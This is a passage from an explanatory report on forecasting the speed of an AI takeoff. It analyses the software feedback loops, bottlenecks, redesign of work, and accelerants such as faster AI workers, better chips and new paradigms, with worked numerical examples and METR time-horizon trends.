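A fixed supply of chips also limits the size of new models, and some algorithmic improvements help only large models. The lowest estimate of efficiency growth, 0.09 a year, comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without individual improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

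Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it further has no effect until the company has more chips. Under the milder possibility that Forethought raised, algorithms improve half as fast once training compute stops growing, and Tadepalli's efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54.

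But the growing supply of chips may be why researchers found so many improvements for large models. A company with a fixed supply would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. The historical record can't show how many such algorithms exist, since the leading companies have had little reason to search for them.

### Several loops at once

Although the links within a feedback loop multiply, the effects of separate loops add together, so a weak software loop doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two ways automating research can overcome diminishing returns. Advances in one field make research in others more productive, and a richer economy funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect is strong enough.

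Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The equations then produce infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation of tasks advances fast enough. This condition resembles Tadepalli's condition on capability returns, because both can be met while people still do some tasks, as long as their share shrinks quickly.

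If a 10% friction lowers the strength of the software loop from 1.07 to 0.96, another loop with a strength of 0.1, in which revenue from better AI buys more chips, would bring the total back to 1.06. The extra chips would also relieve the shortage of experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Progress would then depend on how quickly customers adopt AI and companies can build data centres, so frictions outside the laboratory would affect the speed of AI research.

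Uneven progress can also start an acceleration that soon stops. By Amdahl's law, if AI research improves only one of two necessary processes that each use half of an AI system's compute, the system's efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues, who call such an episode a growth spurt, expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can also at most double. A few years of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that no bottleneck lies ahead.

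A similar problem arises if AI improves mainly at optimising algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could plausibly accelerate in software and mathematics while work with less clear measures of success lags behind. Takeoff could then be long even if the software loop's strength is above one, because takeoff ends only when AI can do nearly all human work.

### The time each round takes

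The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test an AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. He proves that AI capability can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it enormously. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into two years, and capability becomes infinite by the end of that time even if each round adds only the same modest amount.

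Any minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth, and Ord thinks a minimum almost certainly exists. How much this friction matters depends on how long the minimum is. Ord describes an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

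If no round can take less than a month, speed doubles five times in the first 46.5 months and then once a month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year. Growth is no longer infinite, but it is still extremely fast. If no round can take less than a year, speed only doubles each year after the first round. Forecasters who want to know whether takeoff will be short therefore need to know the minimum length of a round more than whether the equations reach infinity.

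Ord also doubts that measured returns can settle whether a loop will explode, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves at every level of capability, including levels that no AI has reached. Returns above one over some period are evidence for an explosion, but later returns could reverse the result. He adds that outcomes near the threshold are extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI progress are rough. Tadepalli's 1.07 is close to that threshold. Even if AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, growth would keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite.

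## Whether AI can redesign production and research to avoid a bottleneck

The limits on AI research and on the wider economy both come from tasks that AI cannot speed up. Most models of these limits use a fixed list of tasks, but companies can often change how they work so that a slow task matters less. If AI makes such changes faster or more effective than they used to be, these models predict too slow a takeoff.

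### Four ways round a slow task

Suppose a company has ten equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. AI makes nine of the tasks a hundred times as productive. The tenth is a lawyer's review of every contract, which takes as long as before. The CES function then gives

Y = 1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1/1) = 9.2

so output rises about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. The table shows four ways round the lawyer's review.

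| Way round | In the example | What changes in the equation | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The lawyer reviews every contract | Nothing | 9-fold |
| New procedure | Software finds the unusual clauses, so the lawyer works ten times as fast | The task's productivity | 53-fold |
| Regrouping the work | The lawyer reviews one template for every ten contracts | The task's weight | 53-fold |
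| Dropping the task | The company sells on standard terms that need no review | The number of tasks, which falls to nine | 111-fold |
| New organisation | A new company uses standard terms from the start, and customers switch to it | The whole list of tasks and, for the economy, σ | Depends on how many customers switch |

Doing a task ten times as fast has the same effect on output as needing it a tenth as often. Jones and Tonetti's growth model combines each task's weight and productivity into one number, so its results can't show which of the two changed.

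Dropping the task raises output more than either, and the difference grows as AI improves. If AI makes the other nine tasks a further hundred times as productive, output reaches 99 times its original level with the new procedure and about 11,000 times with no review.

A new organisation matters because customers can switch to it even if the old companies never change. Lawyers may limit each old company as much as before while the economy depends less on lawyers. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Mert Demirer and colleagues show mathematically how σ can be higher for an economy than for any firm in it. Each firm in their model needs two kinds of labour in fixed proportions, so its σ is zero. But firms differ in how well they use the same AI, and those that use it worst close when wages rise. Their combined output can therefore behave like a CES function with σ above zero.

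### Why σ may be higher over decades than over a year

Over a year, a company mostly has to use its existing equipment and methods, but over decades people can invent methods that suit whichever inputs have become cheap. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of compute, and each research method needs labour and compute in fixed proportions.

| Method | Labour per result | Compute per result | Results with 1 unit of labour | With 16 | With 256 |
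|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Very careful | 16 | 1/16 | 0.06 | 1 | 16 |

With any single method, extra labour soon stops helping. But if the laboratory always switches to the best method, its results grow with the square root of its labour, as they would if σ were one. This growth continues only while researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. If nobody finds the very careful method, the laboratory never gets more than four results.

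Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) credits this explanation to Charles Jones. It notes that long-run growth fits a σ of one, while most estimates of σ cover short periods and are lower. In the ten-task company, raising σ from 0.5 to one would increase the gain from 9-fold to 63-fold.

The article suggests that compute would at first limit millions of new AI researchers, but that they could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. That seems plausible for the thinking involved. But they would also have to test whether their new methods work, which requires the experiments that are in short supply.

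A takeoff model can also count the same gain twice. Jones and Tonetti point out that long-run estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines are higher than σ because they also reflect the automation of new tasks. A model that already calculates automation should not use such an estimate as its σ. A higher σ makes sense only for changes that the model omits, such as dropping or regrouping tasks.

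### New procedures for old tasks

Jones and Tonetti include redesign in their model as new procedures for a fixed list of tasks, such as the satellite-guided tractor for tilling soil. Each task can have any number of procedures:

Xᵢ = b₁K₁ + b₂K₂ + … + c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + …

Each b or c is the amount of the task that one unit of capital or labour does under a given procedure. The firm uses only the cheapest procedure, so inventing a better one has the same effect as raising the task's productivity.

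This device assumes that every task is something people have always done and will always need. Whether that is reasonable depends on how broad the listed tasks are. Email is a new procedure for "send a message", but it removes the task "stamp the envelope". If the tasks are broad enough, nearly any past redesign counts as a new procedure.

The forecast therefore already largely reflects past redesign, even though the model leaves redesign out. This omission makes the forecast too slow only if AI leads to more or better redesign than before.

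Redesign can also add tasks. Computers, for example, created the work of repairing them and entering data into spreadsheets. Jones and Tonetti note that new tasks could easily reduce output when every task is essential. They also tried a version of their model in which people invent new goods that need new tasks, but it was much more complicated and many of its predictions were the same.

Suppose the ten-task company adopts standard terms that remove the lawyer's review but lead to disputes, which need half as much human work as the review did. Output then rises 17-fold, compared with 111-fold if there were no disputes.

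### Chains of steps

Companies can also regroup their work so that people check it less often. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, AI can do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and a worker checks only the final result.

Suppose three neighbouring steps each take a worker two hours by hand. Each time AI attempts a step or a chain of steps, the worker spends an hour instructing it and checking the result. AI succeeds 90% of the time on the outer steps but only 40% of the time on the middle one. Automating the middle step by itself is not worthwhile, because AI would need 2.5 attempts on average, which would take the worker 2.5 hours instead of two.

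But if the worker does the middle step by hand, they have to check two separate AI results, and the three steps take 4.2 hours. If AI does all three in a row, they take 3.1 hours, even though it often has to start again. The middle step is therefore worth automating when AI also does the steps on either side, even though it is the one AI does worst.

AI helps less when the tasks it can do are scattered through a job. The paper contrasts preparing a lecture with tutoring a student. Finding sources, making slides and thinking up examples are consecutive steps in preparing a lecture, so AI can do them as one chain. A tutor does the same things between exchanges with the student, and each exchange interrupts the chain.

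To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined three kinds of data on 872 occupations: people's ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, records of conversations showing which tasks people used Claude for, and GPT-5-mini's ordering of each occupation's tasks. Fire service supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, 32% of which suit AI. But people use AI for a larger share of the tasks in the jobs where the suitable ones are next to one another.

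To measure how scattered the suitable tasks are, the researchers counted how many tasks an occupation would have if each run of consecutive suitable tasks were merged into one, then divided by the original number. In occupations where this ratio was 0.1 higher, the share of tasks done by AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. With a stricter definition of suitable tasks, the estimate was too imprecise to show an effect.

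The results don't prove that scattering causes lower use. A language model supplied the order of tasks, though other prompts gave similar results. The results also compare occupations at a single point in time, so they can't show how quickly companies could rearrange the work.

In the long run, firms in the model can also redraw the boundaries between jobs, and most of the gain may come then. In one example, a product needs a short, skilled step that is hard for AI and a long step that is easy for it. Producing it without AI costs 18. As AI improves, it takes over the easy step, and the cost falls gradually to about 12.5. Once AI succeeds on a standard task about 77% of the time, it becomes cheaper to have a single, less-skilled worker supervise both steps as a chain. Further improvement then cuts the cost to 2.

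Factory electrification followed a similar pattern. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shafts, and build lighter, single-storey factories. Owners building a new factory could use this layout from the start, but those with an old one had to abandon buildings and equipment that still worked.

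### Research that needs less compute

Some kinds of AI research need much less compute than others, so a laboratory with abundant AI labour could concentrate on the kinds that need less. Forethought's examples include better-designed experiments, small experiments, software that helps an existing model do more, and AI that generates useful training data. It argues that compute blocks an intelligence explosion only if it limits *every* route, and calls this a "strongest link" view of research.

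If five routes each had an independent 30% chance of avoiding the compute limit, the chance that at least one would succeed is 83%. But the routes could easily fail together, because researchers have to test the results of all of them. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the chance would remain 30%.

Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, but concedes that compute limits could take effect much sooner than it expects.

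Small experiments save the most compute when researchers have many ideas to test. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas and can test each at a thousandth of full scale. Running all the small tests and then trying the best three ideas at full scale takes as much compute as 3.1 full-scale experiments, instead of 100. The three full-scale tests use nearly all of that compute, so making the small tests even smaller would save almost nothing more. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* attributes this argument to sceptics, who say researchers eventually have to verify ideas with experiments that need a lot of compute.

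The saving also depends on whether small tests identify the right ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls this a key question in the debate about an intelligence explosion.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models of two designs: the transformer, which is behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 1/8 as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 as much to reach a higher level. They estimate a ratio of 1/77 at the scale of leading models in 2017. A small test would therefore have picked the better design but greatly underestimated its value. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's article similarly objected that the transformer is a huge improvement even at very small scale.

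Small tests have misled researchers too. In 2020, a team at OpenAI used them to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Later researchers found that the resulting rule put too much compute into model size, partly because the test models were so small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the mistake wasted little compute at the sizes the OpenAI team tested and more as models grew, though less than tenfold across much of the range developers now use.

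Testing improvements one at a time can also exaggerate their combined value, because accelerants, like frictions, can overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate tests, they got a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but using all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

Another option is to work on data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. AI workers could write exercises, filter text and build practice environments for the next model, which needs much more labour than compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* agrees that AI could automate some of this work. But a laboratory still has to train a model to find out whether the data help, and AI can't write down facts about the world that nobody has observed.

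Simulation can replace physical experiments, such as trying out a robot's movements or testing how a molecule binds to a protein. This saves laboratory time but uses compute, so it helps other fields more than AI research. Forethought notes that unlimited AI researchers could in principle work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running it on a computer, but accepts that this isn't feasible in practice. The AI researchers themselves run on chips, so they would use far more compute than the experiment they replaced. Simulation also works only where people understand the system well enough to describe it. It can rule out a poor drug candidate but may miss a side effect that depends on unknown biology.

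### Bottlenecks that are harder to avoid

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. A task is bottleneck work if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. All other work is supplementary, meaning that output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. He suggests that the arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

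This definition also includes tasks that don't cap output. In a CES function with σ of two, the economy can grow without limit while one task stays fixed, but that task becomes ever more valuable, so Restrepo would still call it a bottleneck. A bottleneck in his sense can therefore slow growth a little or stop it.

Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work if AI can do every task with a finite amount of compute and the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. If a fixed number of people kept doing a bottleneck task, its value would rise until automating it was worthwhile. The proof shows where the incentives lead but not how quickly, so it is little help in estimating the length of takeoff. Restrepo also assumes that computers can do physical work by controlling machines, given enough compute and energy.

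Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops that assumption and lets some essential physical tasks remain impossible to automate, for example because robots use too much energy or react too slowly. He combines physical and cognitive work with σ equal to one, so these tasks slow growth without stopping it. If the two kinds of work have equal weight, and compute grows by 20% a year while physical work stays constant, output grows by 10% a year. With σ below one, growth would eventually stop.

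In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. These figures only illustrate the model. He treats an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity per second as capacity per year, and assumes a workforce equivalent to half a million full-time workers. Correcting only the capacity reduces the 92 years to about six. Also raising the workforce to a billion gives about 44 years.

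Some processes take a fixed time however much labour is available. Concrete, for example, needs weeks to reach its intended strength. Pouring more at once lets a builder finish more buildings a year, but doesn't make the first one ready any sooner. A builder can sometimes avoid the wait by using steel or prefabricated parts, so a fixed delay is a firm limit only when there is no substitute.

Energy and materials limit what new procedures can achieve. Making aluminium from ore requires a minimum amount of energy, set by the chemistry, that no better process can reduce. Recycling aluminium takes far less energy, but the supply of scrap limits how much can be recycled.

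When the law requires a person to do a task, better AI may not speed it up at all. A change in the law could remove the task immediately, but new laws can also add tasks. Public opposition can also stop a project that is technically ready. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers can try to build elsewhere, but they then need land, power and permission there.

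Buyers may also want a person to do the work. Restrepo doubts that they will insist on it, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. In his model, more compute makes up for the missing human touch.

This argument is convincing where the buyer mainly wants a result, such as a cure, but less so where the person is part of what the buyer wants, as at a live concert. Even if demand for human musicians lasted, it would matter little for takeoff, because it needn't slow AI research or the rest of the economy. Restrepo also counts judges' work as supplementary, which is more doubtful. If disputes grow with the economy and only people may settle them, slow courts could delay investment everywhere.

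### New firms and the cost of starting again

New firms built around AI could avoid many of the frictions that slow existing ones. They have no old software to connect, no staff to retrain and no managers whose jobs depend on the current process. They can also choose products that suit AI, such as insurance with a few standard policies that software can approve. If customers switch to such firms, forecasts based on how slowly existing companies change will be too pessimistic.

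But replacing existing firms takes time. New firms that start with 1% of a market and double their share every year need more than five and a half years to reach half of it. They also rely on the same power grid, courts and regulators as existing firms, so they avoid frictions inside a company more easily than frictions outside it.

Redesign also takes money and effort before it brings benefits, so measured productivity dips and then rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. AI may plan a new process quickly, but people still have to build the equipment, try it out and fix what goes wrong. AI could shorten this work more in software, where a company can test a new process on copies of its data, than in factories.

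The redesigned process may have a new bottleneck. If AI writes all of a company's code, for example, people may spend their time checking it. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer when the chain has more steps. That may hold for a report whose conclusions are easy to verify, but not for a long program in which an early mistake is hard to find. If each added step makes checking take longer, long chains save less time and checking may become the bottleneck.

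### Example: developing a drug

Drug development includes steps of almost every kind. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years. The durations in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Years now | Can AI help redesign it? | Years under current rules | Years if the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 4 | Yes, with a new procedure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | Only if the regulator accepts simulations in place of some tests | 1 | 0.5 |
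| Early trials | 3 | Partly, by merging two trials and removing the gap between them | 2 | 2 |
| Recruiting patients for the final trial | 1 | Yes, with a new procedure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Following those patients | 2 | Only if the regulator accepts an earlier sign of benefit | 2 | 0.5 |
| Regulator's review | 1 | Only if the regulator changes its own process | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 12 | | 7 | 4.25 |

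Redesigning everything the current rules allow would make development 1.7 times as fast, and changing the rules as well would make it 2.8 times as fast. The regulator's decisions therefore matter more than further improvements in AI's molecule design, which could save at most another half year.

A company can also skip some steps by changing the product. For example, a new use for an approved drug needs no new molecule and may need less early safety testing. Starting a new company helps less in drug development than in many industries, because the new company faces the same regulator and needs the same patients.

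AI could also raise the number of new drugs without making any single one arrive sooner. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, and AI raises this to two in ten by choosing better targets. The same number of trials then yields twice as many new drugs, even though each trial takes as long as before.

The number of willing patients could then become the limit. If 20,000 people with a disease are willing to join final trials and each trial needs 2,000 of them, only ten trials can run at once. If each trial follows patients for two years, at most five can finish each year, however many good candidates AI designs. If the regulator accepted a sign of benefit after six months, the same pool of patients would be enough for up to twenty trials a year.

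## Accelerants that the models leave out

Redesigning work lets a company get more out of the AI it already has. Other accelerants make better AI arrive sooner or supply more chips to run it on. Most takeoff models include some of these, so anyone adjusting a forecast for a missing accelerant should first check that the equations don't already include it.

| Accelerant | Included in | Missing from | When it could start to matter |
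|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers that think faster and never rest | Full Takeoff Model | Tadepalli's model, as far as speed is concerned | As soon as AI can do the work |
| Research into better chips | Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* | AI Futures Model, Tadepalli's model | Once factories produce the new chips |
| Chip production that grows faster because AI labour concentrates on it | None of these | All of these | After new factories open |
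| A richer economy that buys more chips | Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* | AI Futures Model, Tadepalli's model | Late in takeoff |
| Larger or more frequent breakthroughs than in the past | None of these | All of these | At any time |

### Multiplying the advantages of AI workers

An AI system with the same knowledge as a person could still get much more done. In an appendix to *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates four advantages that could make this possible.

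| Advantage | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | AI might think 1,000 times as fast as a person |
| No sleep or leisure | 3 | People work about 8 hours in 24 |
| Motivation | 2 | A guess |
| Top-level skill | 100 | The most productive people earn over $1 million a year, and the global average is about $10,000 |

Together, these advantages make an AI worker 6,000 times as productive. Davidson uses his judgement to reduce this figure. For research, he drops the skill factor, leaving 60, because most researchers are already near the top of the global range. For goods and services, he also drops the speed factor, leaving 6. He doubts that AI could make everybody a hundred times as productive without knowing the context of their jobs. The Full Takeoff Model already uses 60 and 6, so adding these advantages to its forecast would count them twice.

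Davidson counts a thousandfold gain in speed as a factor of only 10 because he compares one fast researcher with 1,000 ordinary ones, who duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at two thirds, the 1,000 achieve 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times as much as one ordinary researcher, while the fast researcher achieves 1,000 times as much. The factor grows as duplication worsens, from 2 when λ is 0.9 to 32 when λ is 0.5. A forecaster who assumes more friction from duplication should therefore also assume more acceleration from speed.

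It makes sense to multiply hours, speed and quality because, unlike the frictions on many lists, they all act on the same output. A worker who puts in three times the hours at twice the pace does six times the work.

However, Davidson's factors overlap. Many top earners are highly motivated and work long hours, so the factor of 100 for skill already includes part of the separate factors for motivation and hours. Incomes also depend on the country people live in and the equipment they use. If hours and motivation explain a threefold difference in income, the product falls from 6,000 to 2,000.

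Errors also compound more when the factors are large. If all four of Davidson's estimates are 50% too high, their product is five times too high. If a forecaster overestimates four frictions by the same proportion, assuming 15% each when the true figure is 10%, the estimate of remaining output is only a fifth too low. A forecaster therefore needs better evidence to multiply large advantages than to multiply small frictions, and Davidson has little evidence for any of the four estimates.

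The exact product matters little, though, as long as people still do some of the tasks. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, σ is two thirds, and output has doubled because the displaced workers moved to the other half. Making the AI workers 60 times as productive raises output to 6.3 times its original level. Making them 6,000 times as productive raises it to 7.8 times, and no further gain in their productivity can raise it above 8 times.

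The product matters much more once AI does all the research. Davidson roughly estimates that doubling software efficiency would by then take 4 million researcher-years. A million AI systems that each matched one human researcher would need four years, but if each were 60 times as productive, they would need 24 days. That assumes they could run enough experiments, which Davidson expects to become difficult at about this point.

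### More and better chips

AI that designs better chips raises computing power only as factories produce those chips. Suppose factories normally produce half as many chips in a year as are already in use. If a new design doubles each chip's performance, total computing power after a year is 2.0 times its starting level instead of 1.5, a gain of a third. The gain grows as the new chips replace the old ones.

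Expanding production takes longer because companies have to build and equip factories. Davidson assumes that AI adds only as many percentage points to the growth of chip spending as it adds to the growth of the whole economy. If AI raised world economic growth from 3% to 5% a year, spending on chips would grow by 24% a year instead of 22%.

Suppose instead that AI labour concentrated on the chip industry and doubled the growth rate of chip spending to 44%. After five years, annual spending would be 2.7 times as high as with growth of 24%. In Davidson's example, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so it would grow by a factor of 2.7 in a little under a year. This accelerant would therefore have little effect in a takeoff of two or three years, but could matter a great deal in one that lasted ten. It would be weaker if some steps take a fixed time. Davidson asks, for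 example, whether chip production depends on crystals that need months to grow.

### A richer economy

AI that increases the world's output also increases the money available for chips. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes, some of that money could pay for collecting data as well. In a simple version of his model without bottlenecks, Davidson calculates AI's contribution to economic growth as

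½ × share of cognitive tasks automated × growth rate of effective compute

If effective compute grows by 100% a year, automating 10% of tasks adds 5 percentage points to growth and automating 60% adds 30 points. On these figures, AI contributes more than human investment to the growth of chip spending only after it has automated about 45% of tasks. For software and chip research, the threshold is about 25%, so the wider economy speeds up AI later than AI's own research does. *GATE* delays the economy's effect further by making rapid construction expensive. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds.

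The Full Takeoff Model leaves out AI's help with research outside software and chips. Davidson cites an estimate of one third for r, the number of times productivity doubles with each doubling of cumulative research, across the whole economy. At that rate, doubling productivity would take eight times as much cumulative research. With his r of 5.2 for chips, the same eightfold increase would double performance more than 15 times. The omission therefore makes little difference until AI has multiplied the amount of general research many times over.

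Robots could have a larger effect because they would relieve the shortage of physical labour. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and costs nothing to run. If it worked half as fast and cost $5 an hour to run, it would still pay for itself in 18 weeks. A short payback time would give companies a strong reason to buy robots, but it doesn't show how quickly factories could make them. More robots would also push down wages, so each robot would save less money.

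### New paradigms

Continual learning and much better data efficiency are often discussed as candidates for a new paradigm. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. With continual learning, AI would keep improving as it worked, and copies could share what they learned. If 10,000 copies worked in the same occupation, they could together gain 27 years of experience in a day. They would also learn the context of each job, which would remove one of Davidson's reasons for dropping the hundredfold advantage in skill.

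A data-efficient AI system would need far fewer examples to learn a task. Davidson compares AI training with the human brain to show how much room for improvement there might be. A brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by age 32, while his central estimate for training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms is 10³⁶ operations. The largest training run when he wrote used about 3 × 10²⁴. If an algorithm could learn as efficiently as a brain, the chips of 2022 might have been enough for human-level AI. But the comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over a very long time before any individual began to learn.

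Takeoff models leave out individual breakthroughs, but the past trends they rely on already include the effects of earlier ones. A new paradigm would therefore make a forecast too slow only if breakthroughs became larger or more frequent than before. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A new idea that cut it tenfold would equal about two and a half years of progress at that rate.

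Suppose one such idea has arrived every decade. A forecast that extends the trend already assumes another in the next ten years. Software will be two and a half years ahead of the forecast if two arrive, and the same amount behind if none does. The same reasoning applies to data efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research arguing that most past algorithmic progress made better use of data.

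A smooth trend can include breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the progress they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements that help more at larger scale, chiefly the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The later transformer refinements they tested helped about equally at every scale, as did the choice between two standard methods of adjusting a network during training.

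Davidson gives an example of how the benefit of a single invention can grow. Suppose training on D examples takes 10 × D^1.2 operations with an old algorithm and 1,000 × D^0.8 with a new one. Both take the same number of operations at 100,000 examples, but at 10 billion the new algorithm takes a hundredth as many. Its advantage keeps increasing as training runs grow, which looks like steady progress even if nobody invents anything else.

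Extending the 2012–2023 trend therefore assumes that further advances will contribute as much as the transformer did, so an invention of similar importance might only keep progress on trend. New paradigms are thus a weaker objection to these models than they first appear, unless AI starts to produce breakthroughs more often than people did.

A very large jump, meaning more than ten years' progress at once, could still overturn the forecast. Davidson puts the chance of one around human-level AI at about 6%. He started from a survey in which 20 of 38 technological trends contained such a jump. He divided that rate by four because the survey had looked for trends with jumps, and by four again because general intelligence covers many abilities, AI progress has recently been continuous, and a jump need not come just before human-level AI. He then doubled the result, based on an argument about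 the rapid evolution from apes to humans. Dividing by two each time instead of four would have given about 26%, so the 6% is little more than a guess.

### Why METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024

METR's time horizon may show an accelerant already at work. It doubled about every seven months in METR's original estimate, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Over two years, the horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 116-fold if it doubles every three and a half.

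One explanation is that companies scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. If they began by spending very little on it, they could increase that spending much faster than their total budget. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while total compute triples. It would take up all training compute in just under four years and could then grow only as fast as the total, so the faster trend would be temporary.

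AI assistance with research is a less convincing explanation for the change in 2024. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive in early 2026. Todd calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs compute. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months, not 3.5. AI was also much less useful to researchers in 2024.

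AI assistance better explains the later speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so this speedup comes on top of most of the earlier one. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

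The faster growth could also reflect a lasting change in how AI does long tasks. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might do the same over several months. Todd considers this explanation for a further jump in early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months' progress in about two. He finds a fluke or an unusually large training run more plausible. One of his readers objects that a junior programmer who can complete weeks-long tasks isn't necessarily ready to lead a years-long project.

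The measurement may exaggerate how much progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* warns that the result could depend on which tasks METR chose. METR chose coding tasks, and companies have put particular effort into coding, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The faster trend can bias a forecast in either direction. A model fitted to data from before 2024 leaves out the trend, so its forecast is too slow if the trend lasts. The AI Futures Model includes the trend because it uses recent time-horizon data. If the main cause was a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, extending the trend makes the forecast too fast.

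### When an accelerant adds little

A new paradigm might be of little use until companies have made new hardware for it. The Full Takeoff Model assumes that developers can quickly move existing chips to new uses. Suppose a new kind of AI is ten times as efficient but runs only on a special type of chip that makes up 5% of the world's computing power. It would have half the effective compute of the old kind. The new kind would pull ahead once its chips made up more than 10%, provided the old kind had not improved in the meantime. A new paradigm might also need data that nobody has collected, such as years of recorded work in each job.

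Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so a forecaster can only assign it a probability. If the chance of an extra tenfold improvement is 10% a year, there is a 41% chance of at least one within five years. If each one is worth two and a half years of progress, the average gain over that period is a little over one year. But the most likely outcome is no extra breakthrough, so this accelerant widens the range of a forecast more than it moves the median.

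An accelerant also adds little if it speeds up a task that is not the bottleneck. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one participant reported that faster coding let a team test more product ideas but that it found good ones about as often as before.

The value of each accelerant in AI research depends on what is scarce. If experiments limit progress, AI workers that think faster would mostly wait for results, unless they switched to research that needs less compute. Better chips would allow more experiments. Better data efficiency could allow more on the same chips, because each test would need a shorter training run.

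## When omitted frictions and accelerants cancel out

A few large accelerants can offset many small frictions. To see how, write the ratio of real speed to modelled speed as a product, with one factor for each omission:

real speed / modelled speed = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

A friction has a factor below one and an accelerant has a factor above one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(real speed / modelled speed) = log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₙ

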